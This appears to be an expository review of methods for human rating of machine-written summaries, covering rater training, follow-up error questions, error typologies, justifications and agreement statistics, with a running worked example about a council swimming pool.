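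All three groups did slightly better than the untrained workers, but only the workers with single practice examples improved significantly, to about 55% accuracy. They gained 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, though none of these gains was significant on its own. The examples made workers pay more attention to content, but this hardly made them more accurate. Attention to content matters for summaries too, because fluent models make their mistakes there, and the untrained workers had mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content.

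The experiment shows that a brief tutorial, which is all that many crowd workers get, can't be assumed to work, but training summary raters may still be useful. The workers in the experiment got at most three practice rounds before judging five texts, while Rashkin's raters started with a pilot of 50 to 100 items and got feedback on both the pilot and later work. Checking a summary against its source is also easier to teach than guessing who wrote a text, because the evidence is on the page.

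Research on other kinds of crowd work is more encouraging. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reviews studies in which feedback from experts or fellow workers improved work quality, and practice with feedback also helped on tasks with complicated tools. It also reports that the examples chosen for training can bias workers. For example, raters whose examples of unfaithful summaries all contain wrong numbers may become good at checking numbers but overlook a sale that isn't in the source.

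A team can check whether training was worth the effort by comparing its ratings with gold ratings before and after. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), which studied chatbot responses rather than summaries, used this design. Seven people independently coded a set of responses, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then coded independently again. The researchers compared both rounds with the labels of three experts and calculated how often each pair of coders agreed. If coders agree more with each other after a workshop but no more with the experts, their ratings have become more consistent but not more accurate. The second round should use new items, since coders can remember the answers to the ones they discussed.

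## How do follow-up questions about specific failures work?

Raters see a follow-up question only after they give a particular answer, usually that something is wrong. For example, a rater who answers "no" on the faithfulness of the Marlow Bay summary might object to the invented sale or to the word "Victorian", and a follow-up question asks which. Research teams use follow-ups to check that raters have found a real fault and to learn what kinds of mistakes a summarization system makes.

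### Four follow-ups to one summary

The summary said that the council "voted to close its Victorian swimming pool on Tuesday and will sell the building in August".

With a gate, a bad answer ends the task instead of opening a follow-up question. Rashkin and colleagues and *SEAHORSE* both used one for summaries that raters couldn't understand. The Marlow Bay summary is clear enough to pass. Gates save time, but the later scores cover only the summaries that passed, which can make a system look more faithful. If a system writes 100 summaries, of which 20 are unintelligible and 60 are faithful, its faithfulness score is 60% across all summaries but 75% across those that passed the gate.

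Once a rater has said that the source doesn't support everything in the summary, researchers can ask which words are unsupported. One rater might mark "will sell", another "will sell the building in August", and a third might also mark "Victorian". The researchers then have to decide how much overlap makes two marks the same. Omissions are also hard to mark. If the summary leaves out a repair bill, for example, it contains no words for the rater to select. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, gave raters of machine translations a special tag for omissions.

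The protocol can also give raters a list of error types to choose from. A rater could label the claimed sale as "not in the source", since the story reports no sale, or as "distorts the source", since the story does mention a buyer.

Finally, researchers can ask the rater for the passage that contradicts the summary. Here the rater would copy "The council will reconsider if a buyer comes forward before August", and a researcher could check the rating in seconds by comparing that sentence with the one in the summary. This works less well when the summary invents something. If it had said that residents protested outside the meeting, no sentence in the story would contradict it, and the rater could only report finding no support.

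### The error types in FRANK

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, drew up a menu of factual errors and used it to rate 2,250 news summaries. Applied to the Marlow Bay story, the types look like this:

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation | What happened | The council voted to repair the pool. |
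| Wrong entity | Who or what was involved | The council voted to close the library. |
| Wrong circumstance | When, where, how or how certainly | The council voted to close the pool in August. |
| Unclear reference | A pronoun or similar word points to the wrong thing or to nothing | They voted to close it. |
| Wrong link | The order or cause connecting two statements | The council voted to close the pool after a buyer came forward. |
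| Not in the source | The source doesn't contain the information | Residents protested outside the meeting. |
| Meaningless grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check | The pool council voted have closing. |

There is also an "other" option, which raters hardly needed.

The invented sale fits three of the types, although they look distinct in made-up examples. It is a wrong relation if the rater thinks "will sell" has replaced "will reconsider", a wrong circumstance if the rater thinks the summary has turned a possibility into a certainty, and information not in the source if the rater thinks the story contains no decision to sell. Raters in the study often confused wrong relations with information not in the source, and less often made the same mistake with wrong circumstances.

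Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 4,942 summary sentences. They first said whether the sentence was factual. If it wasn't, they chose one or more error types. Before starting, they completed a tutorial with feedback and had to score at least 85% on a test that included every error type. The researchers also mixed sentences with planted errors into the task and blocked workers who got fewer than half of these right.

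On the first question, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.58. Pagnoni and colleagues also report that 91% of raters agreed with the majority. This figure makes agreement look higher than it was, because it can't fall below 67% with three raters and two possible answers. A figure of 91% implies that all three agreed on about 73% of the sentences. On the type of error, kappa was 0.39, counting only sentences that all three had judged not factual.

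The majority answer also matched one expert's closely, with a kappa of 0.86 on 201 sentences. Pagnoni and colleagues credit the menu, arguing that well-defined categories make the yes/no decision more objective. They cite Falke and colleagues (2019), whose three crowd workers reached only 0.65 with experts. The menu might have helped, but the workers in FRANK had also passed a demanding test and faced hidden checks throughout, and either could explain part of the difference.

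Unclear references caused a different problem. When two raters chose this type and the third disagreed, the third marked no error in 69.7% of cases. This share was significantly higher than for the other types, but it doesn't show how often raters miss unclear references overall, because it excludes sentences where all three agreed and those where at most one rater noticed the error. Raters who have read the article probably fill the gaps themselves, which is why Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first. FRANK's instructions warned about this, but raters still overlooked unclear references. An error menu can't fix that, because raters see it only after they have noticed a problem.

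The finding that 60% of these summaries contained a factual error is out of date, because the models that wrote them are long obsolete. But the breakdown by error type still shows why a team might want more detail than a single faithfulness score provides. Wrong entities and unclear references were the most common errors in the longer summaries, while information not in the source was the most common in the one-sentence summaries.

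### Agreement on the error and on its type

In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) asked Mechanical Turk workers for unusually detailed feedback. The workers decided whether a news summary was consistent with its article and classified any errors as added or distorted information. They then explained their decision, picked a sentence from the article as evidence, wrote instructions for correcting the summary and corrected it themselves. Most of the 2,561 summaries had one rater, but 100 had three.

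Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for whether the summary contained any error, 0.56 for added information and 0.19 for distorted information. The last figure is partly low because distortions were less common, but there is a way to see what it means in practice. If raters report an error in a share *p* of summaries, the chance that a second rater confirms a first rater's report is roughly:

p + alpha × (1 − p)

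In the full collection, raters reported added information in 58.8% of summaries and distortions in 22.0%. If the rates were the same in the 100 shared summaries, a second rater would confirm about 82% of reports of added information but only 37% of reports of distortion.

This makes sense given what raters have to do. In one example, the summary named the television series *Planet Earth II*, and a rater could search the article and see that the name wasn't there. To spot a distortion, the rater has to find the right passage and understand it well enough to see that the summary changed its meaning. In the Marlow Bay story, a careless rater who finds the word "buyer" may stop reading.

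Raters picked the same evidence sentence 44% of the time. That is a weak sign of error, because several sentences can support the same verdict, and there may be no obvious sentence to pick when the summary has added something. The corrected summaries were much more alike than the explanations (72 against 31 on a word-overlap score out of 100), but mostly because raters left most of the original words unchanged. The corrected summaries scored 76 for overlap with the originals, so their similarity to one another isn't good evidence that raters agreed.

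In *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024), Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues split the questions into two rounds. They hired two linguists for news, two attorneys for legislative bills and two doctors for medical articles. In the first round, the experts marked sentences that the source didn't support. In the second, they said whether each marked sentence misrepresented the source or added something to it. For additions, they searched the internet and recorded whether the information was true, had once been true or couldn't be confirmed.

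According to one news summary in the study, "Jeffrey Silberman" had won a prize for the best book "in the English language". Both linguists marked the sentence as containing an error. One classified the error as a misrepresentation because of the phrase about the English language, and the other as an addition because the article didn't give Silberman's first name. Both classifications were reasonable, but they described different errors. This counted as agreement in the first round and disagreement in the second, neither of which is quite right. If the linguists had marked words instead of whole sentences, it would have been obvious why their classifications differed.

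Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023), in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, used a menu of error types similar to FRANK's for summaries of chats and meetings. They first tried Mechanical Turk, with strict entry requirements, but got no meaningful results. They then recruited 12 students, nine of them doctoral students in language technology, who studied the definitions and did two practice tasks. The students worked in six pairs, and every pair agreed less on the type of error (average kappa 0.33) than on whether there was an error (0.49).

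The table compares agreement on the two questions.

| Study | Is there an error? | What type is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues, news | kappa 0.58 | kappa 0.39, unanimous errors only |
| Liu and colleagues, news | alpha 0.53 | alpha 0.56 (added), 0.19 (distorted) |
| Ramprasad and colleagues, news | kappa 0.65 | kappa 0.45 |
| Ramprasad and colleagues, law | kappa 0.17 | kappa 0.17 |
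| Ramprasad and colleagues, medicine | kappa 0.11 | kappa 0.10 |
| Zhu and colleagues, dialogue | kappa 0.39 to 0.59 | kappa 0.25 to 0.44 |

The rows use different coefficients and cover different mixes of errors, so they are weak evidence of which raters were better. For example, the doctors' coefficient was 0.11 despite a raw agreement of 93%. This is another case of the kappa paradox, because only about one medical sentence in 25 was inconsistent.

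Practice with a menu of error types can raise agreement between raters on which type applies. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), which concerns learners' mistakes rather than summaries, two raters with teaching experience labelled three batches and revised the guidelines after discussing each one. Their agreement on error type (alpha) rose from 0.60 to 0.68 and then 0.79. The raters may have become more accurate, or may only have settled on shared conventions.

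### Marking the faulty words

Coherence is harder to judge than faithfulness because there is no source sentence to check against. In *SNAC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had three crowd workers rate the overall coherence of 100 long book summaries from 1 to 5, and agreement (alpha) was only 0.19. They then had workers read summaries of books and films a few sentences at a time, mark faulty words and choose an error type. Alpha was 0.59 for whether a sentence contained a coherence error and 0.69 for whether a passage of two to four sentences did.

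The improvement looks large, but the units were also much shorter, the researchers had reduced the answers to yes or no, and the workers had received individual feedback on a trial task. Any of these changes could have raised alpha without the error menu.

Agreement on exactly which words to mark depended heavily on the type of error. Alpha was 0.69 for characters who appear without an introduction, 0.30 for abrupt changes of scene, 0.13 for contradictions and 0.10 for events or objects that the summary hasn't explained. When one worker marked words as an unexplained event or object, a second worker marked only 11% of those words the same way. Treating overlapping marks as identical raised this to 23%. Readers differ in how much explanation they need, even when the error type is defined exactly.

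Goyal and colleagues found that most marks made by only one worker were justified, so they kept all three workers' marks. They also included grammar and repetition in the menu, although these weren't part of their definition of coherence. This was sensible because raters may report bad grammar as something else if the menu has no place for it. Workers' overall coherence ratings had correlated at least as strongly with the number of language errors (−0.34) as with the number of coherence errors (−0.26).

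In another study, *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 crowd workers were asked to mark errors in one-sentence highlights of hotel descriptions and label them as incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. Despite three pilots and a bonus for passing two attention checks, only 24% of the workers passed. One check included a sentence praising the views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. The company's own experts examined 60 of the marks and found no error in 32 of them, so keeping every mark would have been a mistake.

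The false marks were more common for long descriptions, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as wrong when they couldn't find it quickly. Asking workers for the contradicting passage might have caught some of these, though not the marks for information that was impossible to check.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) had people mark errors in texts generated from data. A manual check of 108 marks found 49 fully correct, 31 incorrect, and 17 that pointed to a real error but gave it the wrong type. The rest were partly correct or impossible to decide. Having someone else review the marks helps, but reviewers can be too trusting. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) planted false error marks in translations and found that reviewers left more of them unchanged than the researchers had expected.

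### When agreement on type covers only shared errors

Raters choose an error type only after reporting an error, so an agreement figure for type depends on which summaries the researchers count. Suppose two raters each flag 30 of 100 summaries as unfaithful. Both flag 18 of the summaries, and they name the same error type for 15 of those 18. Agreement on type is 83% if the researchers count only the summaries that both raters flagged.

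The two raters each flagged 30 summaries and had 18 in common, so at least one rater flagged 42. On 24 of those, the other rater saw no error. The raters agreed on both the flag and the error type for only 15 of the 42, or 36%.

| Summaries counted | Same answer | Total | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both raters | 15 | 18 | 83% |
| Flagged by at least one rater | 15 | 42 | 36% |
| All summaries, with "no error" as a type | 73 | 100 | 73% |

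The last row includes the 58 summaries that neither rater flagged, which is why it is so much higher than the second.

All three figures are correct. The 83% is useful for testing the menu because it measures how consistently two raters name a problem they both saw. It is a misleading measure of how reliably raters identify, say, wrong entities, because it ignores every error that one of them missed. The 18 shared summaries are also likely to contain the most obvious errors, so the raters would probably agree less about the types of less obvious errors.

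*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared error reports by a language model with those by people, on records of AI agents carrying out industrial tasks. The published figures imply that the model and the people both flagged about 142 records and disagreed about the type or location of the error in 32 of them, which gives 77% agreement. Only one side flagged another 48 records, and counting these as disagreements lowers agreement to 58%.

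The 0.39 for error types in FRANK also covers only shared errors, because it includes only sentences that all three raters called not factual. The 11% for unexplained events and objects in *SNAC* counts everything that any worker marked, which is one reason it looks so low. In the hotel study, the overlap between two groups' marks was 0.28 for shorter descriptions and 0.34 for longer ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.11 and 0.20 when the error types also had to match.

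Using an earlier answer to choose passages can also reverse the mix of cases that later raters see. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical chatbot answers, the first raters saw every passage and mostly agreed that there was no error. The experts who reviewed passages with some sign of an error mostly agreed that there was one. Because the two groups judged different mixes of passages, their alphas can't be compared directly.

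A study that uses follow-ups should therefore report how many items each rater flagged, how many they flagged in common, and for how many of those they chose the same type of failure. Readers can then calculate all the percentages.

### Do follow-ups change the first answer?

Follow-up questions make reporting an error more work. A rater who calls a summary faithful can move on, while one who calls it unfaithful may have to mark words, choose an error type and find a passage in the source. Crowd workers paid per summary earn less per hour if they are thorough. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, cite survey research in which people gave incorrect answers to avoid further questions. If raters do the same, follow-ups would make summaries look more faithful than they are, and might raise agreement between raters because more of them would answer "no error".

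In a related experiment, Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 crowd workers to five layouts of a task in which people label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Workers flagged 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both labels were on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through a whole batch for hate speech before returning to it for offensive language. So layout alone can change how often people report a problem. But the experiment didn't test follow-up questions, because workers had to consider both labels whatever they answered. The tweets also had no gold ratings to show which layout was more accurate.

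The closest thing to a comparison of ratings with and without detailed questions comes from machine translation. In the protocol of Kocmi and colleagues, raters mark errors as minor or major and then score the passage from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these scores, and plain scores from other raters who marked no errors, with professionals' detailed error ratings of the same translations. The plain scores had a rank correlation of 0.209 with the professionals' ratings, while scores from two groups who marked errors first reached 0.227 and 0.250. Scores from the group that reached 0.227 also came closer than the plain scores to the professionals' ranking of the translation systems.

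These gains on individual passages are small, and they might not come from the marking, because different raters produced the two kinds of scores. Kocmi and colleagues also had no agreement figure for the plain scores. Their raters marked errors before scoring, so they could see the marks when they chose a score. A true follow-up comes after the first answer and can affect it only if raters can go back and change it, or once they have learned how much extra work a "no" brings.

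The same study gives some reason to keep the follow-ups short. A third group classified every error by type as well as severity, and took a median of 38 seconds per passage, compared with 29. When raters repeated their work two months later, those who classified errors found an error again in 62% of the passages where they had found one before, compared with 70% for those who only marked errors. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that raters skip minor errors to save the effort of classifying them. That would fit the survey research, though the groups were again made up of different people.

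One way to reduce the temptation is to make both answers take similar effort, for example by asking for a supporting passage when the rater says the summary is faithful. Liu and colleagues partly did this by requiring an explanation and evidence for either verdict, but raters who reported an error also had to classify and correct it.

No study has turned up that asked raters of summaries the same first question with and without follow-ups, even among studies from 2025 and 2026, though one may exist. Researchers could run this experiment fairly cheaply by taking summaries with known errors, randomly assigning raters from one pool to the two versions, and counting the known errors and false alarms each group reported. Agreement between raters wouldn't be enough to show whether follow-ups help, since raters who skip the same errors to save time also agree.

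## Do written justifications make ratings more consistent?

Raters can explain a rating in their own words or copy a passage that supports it, instead of choosing an error type from a list. For example, a rater who fails the Marlow Bay summary might write, "It says the council will sell the building, but the story only mentions a possible buyer."

Writing a justification could improve the rating itself, because the rater has to go back to the source to find the relevant line. Researchers can also use the justification to see how the rater understood the instructions, as Rashkin and colleagues did in their pilot, and anyone who reviews the rating later can use it to see what to check.

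On the other hand, raters might go by their first impression and then look for a reason that fits it. Writing takes time and may tire raters. They may also start to avoid answers that are harder to justify. The best evidence on most of these points comes from tasks other than summarization.

### Copying a passage from the source

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how relevant web pages were to a search, such as "dogs for adoption". In one version of the task, workers only chose a rating, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In another, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. The researchers collected five ratings per page for 700 pages in each version and compared them with existing expert judgments. They ignored the copied sentences in this comparison, so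 any improvement came only from requiring workers to provide them.

| Relevant or not relevant | Rating only | Rating with a copied passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |

On these figures, the requirement made ratings more accurate and more consistent, but the agreement figures are hard to reconcile with the rest. About half the pages were relevant, so a kappa of 0.79 means that two workers gave the same answer roughly 90% of the time. If each worker is wrong on 20% of the pages but two workers disagree on only about 10%, they must mostly be wrong about the same pages, and combining five of them could hardly raise accuracy to 92%.

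The gain in accuracy seems more solid. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), a longer account of the same study, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues reanalyzed the 43% of the data they hadn't lost. The copied passage raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points among workers who had done fewer than 20 tasks and by about 15 among the rest.

The researchers suspect that finding a plausible passage to support a random answer is at least as much work as doing the task honestly. If so, the requirement might have made workers read more carefully or driven away those who wanted quick money. Both versions paid five cents per page, and anyone could take part. A team that recruits from an open crowd benefits either way, but a team with a few trained raters might gain much less because it has no careless strangers to drive away.

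The form of the justification may matter too. Kutlu and colleagues cite an image-labelling study (Chang and colleagues, 2017) in which asking workers to explain labels in their own words did not by itself make the labels more accurate. The tasks were too different for this to prove that copied passages work better. However, software can check that a copied passage is in the source, whereas a vague sentence like "This one seems more accurate and reads better to me" would satisfy the 50-character minimum that Nguyen and colleagues set.

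Researchers could also record reasons for their own gold ratings. In a pilot by McDonnell and colleagues, the workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the official judgments. Nobody had recorded the reasons for those judgments, so the team couldn't work out who was right and switched to a different set for the main study.

### Time, fatigue and answers that are hard to justify

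Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds per page when they had to copy a passage to justify their rating, and 27 seconds when they didn't. McDonnell and colleagues conclude that justifications add almost no time, but this applies only to practised workers. Only 8% of workers did that many tasks, though they supplied about half the ratings. Even these workers were much slower at first, and they took longer to get up to speed when they had to copy a passage. Someone who rates only ten summaries would go through most of this slow period and gain little from the speed that follows.

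Other studies found that justifications added more time. Kutlu and colleagues report that when Zaidan and colleagues (2007) asked trusted raters to highlight the words that made a film review positive or negative, the work took twice as long. The slow pilot by Rashkin and colleagues also suggests that justifications add more time.

None of these studies tested whether writing justifications for hours makes ratings worse. In the web-page study, experienced workers were slightly more accurate than newcomers when they had to copy a passage (78.5% against 74.7%), so there is no sign of fatigue. But these workers could stop whenever they liked, and tired workers presumably did, so the result may not apply to salaried raters who have to meet a quota.

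Some answers are also harder to justify than others. One passage about adopting dogs is enough to show that a page is relevant, but no single passage can show that it isn't. Workers who had to justify "not relevant" sometimes pasted an error message or placeholder Latin text, or just wrote "N/A". Kutlu and colleagues considered requiring passages only for relevant pages but did not test this. They worried that workers would then choose "not relevant" to save effort.

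For faithfulness, by contrast, a pass is harder to justify than a fail. The invented sale is enough to fail the Marlow Bay summary, but to prove a summary faithful, a rater would need to cite a passage for every claim in it. Asking for just one passage would even out the effort, but one passage is weak evidence that the whole summary is correct.

### Using a justification to correct a rating

McDonnell and colleagues also tried showing one worker's rating and passage to a second worker, who could confirm or change the rating. In an example from their pilot, a worker had rated a page "definitely not relevant" to the search for dogs but copied a passage about dogs that needed a new home. The reviewer noticed the contradiction, which the rating alone would not have shown, and corrected the rating.

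Reviewers reportedly corrected 82% of the original errors and introduced none, which would raise accuracy from 78% to 96%. The published accuracy is 96% for one worker and four reviewers combined, but 85% for one worker and one reviewer. The difference may come from how Kutlu and colleagues combined the two answers. They settled ties as "not relevant", which would cancel every correct change from "not relevant" to "relevant". If that is the reason, it would be better to use the reviewer's answer when the two disagree.

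Reviewers also agreed with each other more than in the other versions, with a kappa of 0.85. They had all seen the same earlier rating and passage, which would make their answers more alike even if it didn't make them better. Accuracy, measured against expert judgments, also improved in this study, but a team without gold ratings couldn't tell whether its own had.

Passages can also help researchers decide which ratings to keep. When McDonnell and colleagues dropped ratings whose passages had little in common with those of other workers, the accuracy of five workers' combined ratings rose from 92% to 96%. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), a larger follow-up with about 25,000 ratings, found that the same method lowered accuracy, so an unusual passage doesn't reliably indicate a bad rating.

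Another option is to show a justification to someone who gave the opposite answer. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) did this with workers who had to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a particular place. The rules for this task are not entirely obvious. For example, workers are allowed to assume that a national politician has lived in the country, but not that someone who works in a city has lived there.

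In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. The researchers then selected workers whose own justifications scored as complex on a readability formula, and individual accuracy rose from 58% to 78%. This filter may not be dependable, though, because *Cicero* later tested it on the same kind of question and found that it had little effect.

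*Cicero* put workers with opposing answers into a live chat so they could respond to each other's reasoning. The workers' training had included practice in recognizing a good argument. On 23 difficult questions about where people had lived, discussion raised average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for showing workers a single counterargument, as in *MicroTalk*. The comparison was small, with 38 workers in the discussion groups and 12 in the counterargument group.

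The team also tried a word game with about seven to ten possible answers per question, and accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The test had only 12 workers, seven questions and no comparison group, and workers earned a bonus if their final answer was correct.

A discussion about where someone had lived took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, including time spent waiting for the other person to reply, compared with 14 seconds for reading one counterargument and reconsidering. Workers who had been through discussions got 73.9% of new questions right when answering alone, compared with 66.7% for workers who had not argued at all. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so teams can't count on a few discussions to improve later ratings.

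Neither McDonnell and colleagues nor *Cicero* asked anyone to rate a summary. The results from *Cicero* are most relevant to questions that raters can settle by checking the text and the rules, such as whether the Marlow Bay council decided to sell the pool. They are less relevant to whether leaving out the £2.1 million repair bill is a serious fault. That question has no right answer, so a debate might favour the more persuasive rater.

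### Turning explanations into new scores

Two raters can notice the same fault but choose different labels for it. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for this by using raters' explanations to place their ratings on a common scale. The raters judged answers to questions about documents, mainly on whether they left out important information, which is similar to judging a summary's coverage.

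After a qualification process, eight Mechanical Turk workers rated answers as complete or as missing minor, major or all information. They explained each rating and listed any sentences from the document that the answer should have covered. Five workers rated each answer, producing about 12,600 ratings.

GPT-4 then converted the ratings into scores from 0 to 100. It received the document, the worker's label, explanation and list of missing sentences, and the following rubric:

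- If the answer is complete, give 100 points.
- If it is missing minor details, deduct 5 to 30 points depending on how serious they are.
- If it is missing a major part of the information, deduct at least 40 points, and more than 50 if it gives less than half of the correct information.
- If it contains nothing correct but has some marginally relevant information, deduct 70 points.
- If it contains nothing correct although the document has the information, deduct 100 points.

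The prompt told GPT-4 to score the answer from the worker's feedback instead of judging it directly. The researchers rescaled only the two middle labels, because explanations for "complete" and "missing all" rarely had enough detail to justify an adjustment.

Suppose two raters judge how well the Marlow Bay summary covers the story. Both write that it leaves out the repair bill, but one calls this a minor omission and the other a major one. A fixed conversion of "minor" to 70 points and "major" to 30 puts their scores 40 points apart. Using the rubric, GPT-4 might deduct 30 points for the first judgment and 40 for the second, giving scores of 70 and 60.

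Even so, rescaling did not make workers agree more. Wadhwa and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which shows how similarly two workers rank the same answers, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.33 before rescaling and 0.32 after. They consider this a good result because they reasonably wanted finer scores that preserved real differences of opinion.

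To check the scores, three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the workers' ratings. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by a mean of 8.1 points. Converting the four labels to fixed scores of 100, 70, 30 and 0 gave a mean difference of 10.1 points. Replacing each label with the average of GPT-4's scores for that label reduced this to 8.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from spacing the labels better, and the individual explanations added little.

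The experts also started from the workers' ratings and explanations, so the test shows that GPT-4 could apply the rubric roughly as people do, but not that the new scores described the answers more accurately. If a worker overlooks an omission, GPT-4 will probably miss it too, as will an expert who relies on that worker's explanation.

Raters who explain their ratings can still weigh the same fault differently. Workers had to explain every one of the original ratings, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.33 for whether an answer was complete. In one example, several workers noted that the answer left out the possibility that Sherpas might not return, but they disagreed about whether the omission was major or minor.

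### Justified ratings of book summaries

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected reasons for ratings of actual summaries. They hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure, because paying someone to read a whole novel to check a summary would be too expensive. Five language models summarized each of 26 books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into separate claims.

Raters labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. The form also had spaces for a reason and for quotations from the book. Each set of five summaries took about 11 hours and cost $200, and the whole collection of 3,158 claims cost $5,200. Raters supplied quotations for 3,051 claims but reasons for only 1,513, less than half of the total.

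For two of the books, the researchers found another rater who had read them. The two ratings matched on 91.3% of 115 claims, with a kappa of 0.62. This is good agreement for faithfulness, but the kappa is based on only ten disagreements, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 0.84.

The study can't show whether giving reasons made the raters more consistent, because nobody rated the same claims without being asked for reasons. The raters also knew the books well and judged one claim at a time, and most of the claims were faithful. Any of these could explain why their answers matched so often. Liu et al. and Nguyen et al. also required reasons from all their raters, so they had no comparison either. Rashkin et al. dropped the requirement after their pilot, but other things changed at the same time.

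One rater in *FABLES* said they could tell "right away" whether a claim about a book's themes was true, but sometimes struggled to find a quotation to prove it. In such cases the rater reached a verdict before finding the evidence, so a quotation doesn't necessarily show how the rater decided. The verdict may still be right, since knowledge of a whole book may be a better basis for it than any one passage.

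The researchers used the raters' written reasons to sort the errors. About half of the unfaithful claims they analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, not by finding a contradictory sentence in the book. They left out 42 of the 247 unfaithful claims because the raters' notes were unclear.

The quotations were less useful for checking the labels later. Kim and colleagues found that they often gave too little context for someone who hadn't read the book. This is a bigger problem for novels than for news. Anyone can read the Marlow Bay story in a few seconds and check a rater's objection, but checking a claim about a character's motives may require reading the whole book.

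### Reasons written by a model

A language model can also write the reasons, which raters read before they decide. Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who saw the critiques found flaws that they would otherwise have missed. For example, a critique might point out that the Marlow Bay story doesn't report a sale, and the rater could confirm this in the story. Finding more real flaws makes a rating better informed, but it doesn't show that raters agree more. Wadhwa and colleagues considered using that study's data but found that no item had critiques from several people, which they would have needed to study agreement.

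Raters may also accept a model's reasons without checking them. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to everyday questions on a five-point scale. Some saw an argument written by GPT-4o for the answer, some saw one against it, and others saw both. The researchers compared these ratings with those that other people had given the same answers in an earlier study, without arguments.

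The arguments did not add any evidence about the situation, but people changed their ratings anyway. These are the average ratings for questions about social situations:

| Arguments shown | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

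Arguments against correct answers had the largest effect, lowering the average rating by 1.39 points. Even arguments for correct answers lowered it slightly. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", people wonder whether it is more than plausible.

In every condition, the arguments made correct and incorrect answers harder to tell apart. This also happened with general knowledge questions, where the difference shrank from 1.94 points to between 1.05 and 1.46. Showing arguments for both sides did not restore the original difference. Similarly, in early tests by Drapeau and colleagues, workers who saw human-written arguments for both answers at the start were no more likely to choose the right one.

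Summary raters have an advantage over the people in this experiment because they can check an argument against the source. That helps with an invented sale, but much less with a critique that calls the missing repair bill "a serious omission". If every rater sees that critique, they may all lower their scores and agree more closely, whether or not the omission is serious. A fair test of model-written critiques would therefore include both good and flawed summaries, and count how often raters accept false criticisms and how many real flaws they find. Collecting ratings before and after raters see the critique would also show which ratings it changed.

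## Do raters agree more when they judge one fact at a time?

Even raters who explain their ratings can weigh the same fault differently. One way to avoid this is to break the content into small units, such as "Repairs would cost £2.1 million", and ask raters a yes/no question about each. Researchers then calculate the summary's score from the answers, so raters don't have to decide how much each fault matters.

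To measure coverage, raters check whether the machine's summary contains each unit from a reference summary. To measure faithfulness, they check each unit from the machine's summary against the source.

### From the Pyramid method to single references

The best-known early version, the Pyramid method (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, *The Pyramid Method*, 2007), measures coverage. Several people summarize the same material, and annotators look for facts that recur in different words. Each fact's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. In one set of six summaries about an industrial espionage case, all six included the fact that a manager named Lopez had left General Motors for Volkswagen, so it had a weight of 6. The date, March 1993, appeared in three summaries and had a weight of 3.

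A machine summary's score is the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total possible with the same number of facts. A fact's weight is the number of human summaries that mention it. Suppose four people summarize the Marlow Bay story. All four mention the vote, three mention the repair bill and one mentions that the pool opened in 1898. A machine summary with only the vote and the opening date has a total weight of 4 + 1 = 5. The two facts with the highest weights would give 4 + 3 = 7, so the score is 5/7, or 0.71. Raters don't have to decide how important the repair bill is, because its weight comes from counting the summaries that mention it.

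Raters can match facts this way with little training. In a 2005 evaluation, six pairs of untrained volunteers reached alphas between 0.49 and 0.68, although they had to search each 250-word summary for 88 to 171 facts. But the method is expensive because it needs several human summaries and someone to merge their facts.

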